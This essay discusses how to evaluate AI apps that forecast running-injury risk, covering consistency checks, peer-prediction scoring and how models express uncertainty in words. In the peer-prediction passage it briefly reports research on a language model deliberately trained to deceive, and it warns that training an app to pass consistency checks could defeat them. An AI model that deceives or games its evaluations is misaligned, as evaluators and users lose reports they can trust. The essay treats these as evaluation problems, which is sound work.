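One way to score an adviser's probabilities immediately is to check whether they are consistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 1. An outcome also can't be more likely than something it implies, so an app shouldn't give a 60 percent chance that injuries will fall by at least a fifth in a trial and a 50 percent chance that they will fall at all.

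Another check links a forecast to evidence that hasn't arrived yet:

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,\big(1-P(B)\big)$$

Let $B$ be the event that the next cohort study finds a link, and $A$ the event that a ratio cap works in a trial. If an app gives $B$ a 50 percent chance, and gives $A$ a 60 percent chance if $B$ happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, then its overall probability for $A$ must be 40 percent. If it gives 70 percent instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, and the evaluator can mark it down without waiting for either result.

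Paleka and colleagues measured each contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. Among the 2024 models they tested, those with fewer contradictions also had better Brier scores once the events resolved, and for some checks the correlation exceeded 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate. Consistency seems to result from good forecasting, and training an app to pass the checks could make them unreliable as a test.

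The checks also cannot detect a false belief that someone holds consistently. A supporter who gives the ratio cap a 90 percent chance of working and a critic who gives it 10 percent can both pass every check.

Peer prediction scores answers against one another. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a helper model predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the helper saw earns

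$$\ln P(\text{other's answer}\mid\text{this answer})-\ln P(\text{other's answer})$$

Suppose the helper gives a 50 percent chance that one coach will call the 15 km run too long, and raises it to 80 percent after reading a second coach's assessment. The second coach scores $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx 0.47$. An assessment too vague to change the prediction scores zero.

The method is good at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues used it to restore most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive. The helper they used was about 60 times smaller than the model. They also proved that nobody gains by lying when the others are honest, if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers relate. If their beliefs differ, this still holds approximately, provided that many participants and helpers are drawn from the same varied population. In the dispute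 over training load, helpers that had learned mainly from one side's papers wouldn't meet that condition.

The proof concerns honesty, though, and honest people can share a mistake. Coaches who all learned the ratio from the 2016 consensus statement would score well because their answers would help predict one another's. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI agents ranked experimental conditions by expected result. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agents' agreement with one another was 0.52 and their agreement with the measurements was 0.33. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose many of the tasks for being difficult for one of the models. Still, peer prediction can't detect this kind of error because it never compares the answers with a measurement.

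### What "probably" means

Runners rarely see probabilities. An app is more likely to say that a long run "may" or "probably will" raise the risk of injury, and an evaluator can't score those words without assigning them probabilities. If the predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.36 if "probably" means 60 percent and 0.81 if it means 90 percent.

The evaluator could let each model define its own terms for uncertainty, but that works only if the model uses them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 question sets. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence in a statement by how few of the other answers contradicted it. They averaged that confidence for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

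Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different phrases also had similar averages, so a change of wording often signalled little change in confidence.

Most models ranked phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A runner might reasonably notice whether an app hedges at all, but has little reason to read much into "possibly" rather than "probably". A model can also be confident and wrong, since one that repeats the danger zone in every answer would count as highly confident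 by this measure.

There is less evidence on how people act on hedged advice. Liu and Cohan cite research in which people judged a model's credibility better and worked with it more accurately when its confidence was given in words rather than numbers. They also cite evidence that confident wording can mislead people and make them rely on a model too much. Neither finding shows whether a runner would shorten a long run after reading in an app that it "may" cause injury.

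An evaluator could score the probability that runners take from the advice, as well as the app's own forecast. Suppose an app correctly puts the chance of some outcome at 30 percent but tells runners only that it "may well happen", and they take that to mean 60 percent. The app's forecast has an expected Brier score of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. The runners' 60 percent scores $0.3^2+0.21=0.30$, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by ignoring the app and assuming 50 percent. The evaluator could also randomly vary the wording for the 42 km week and record how many runners still do the 15 km run.
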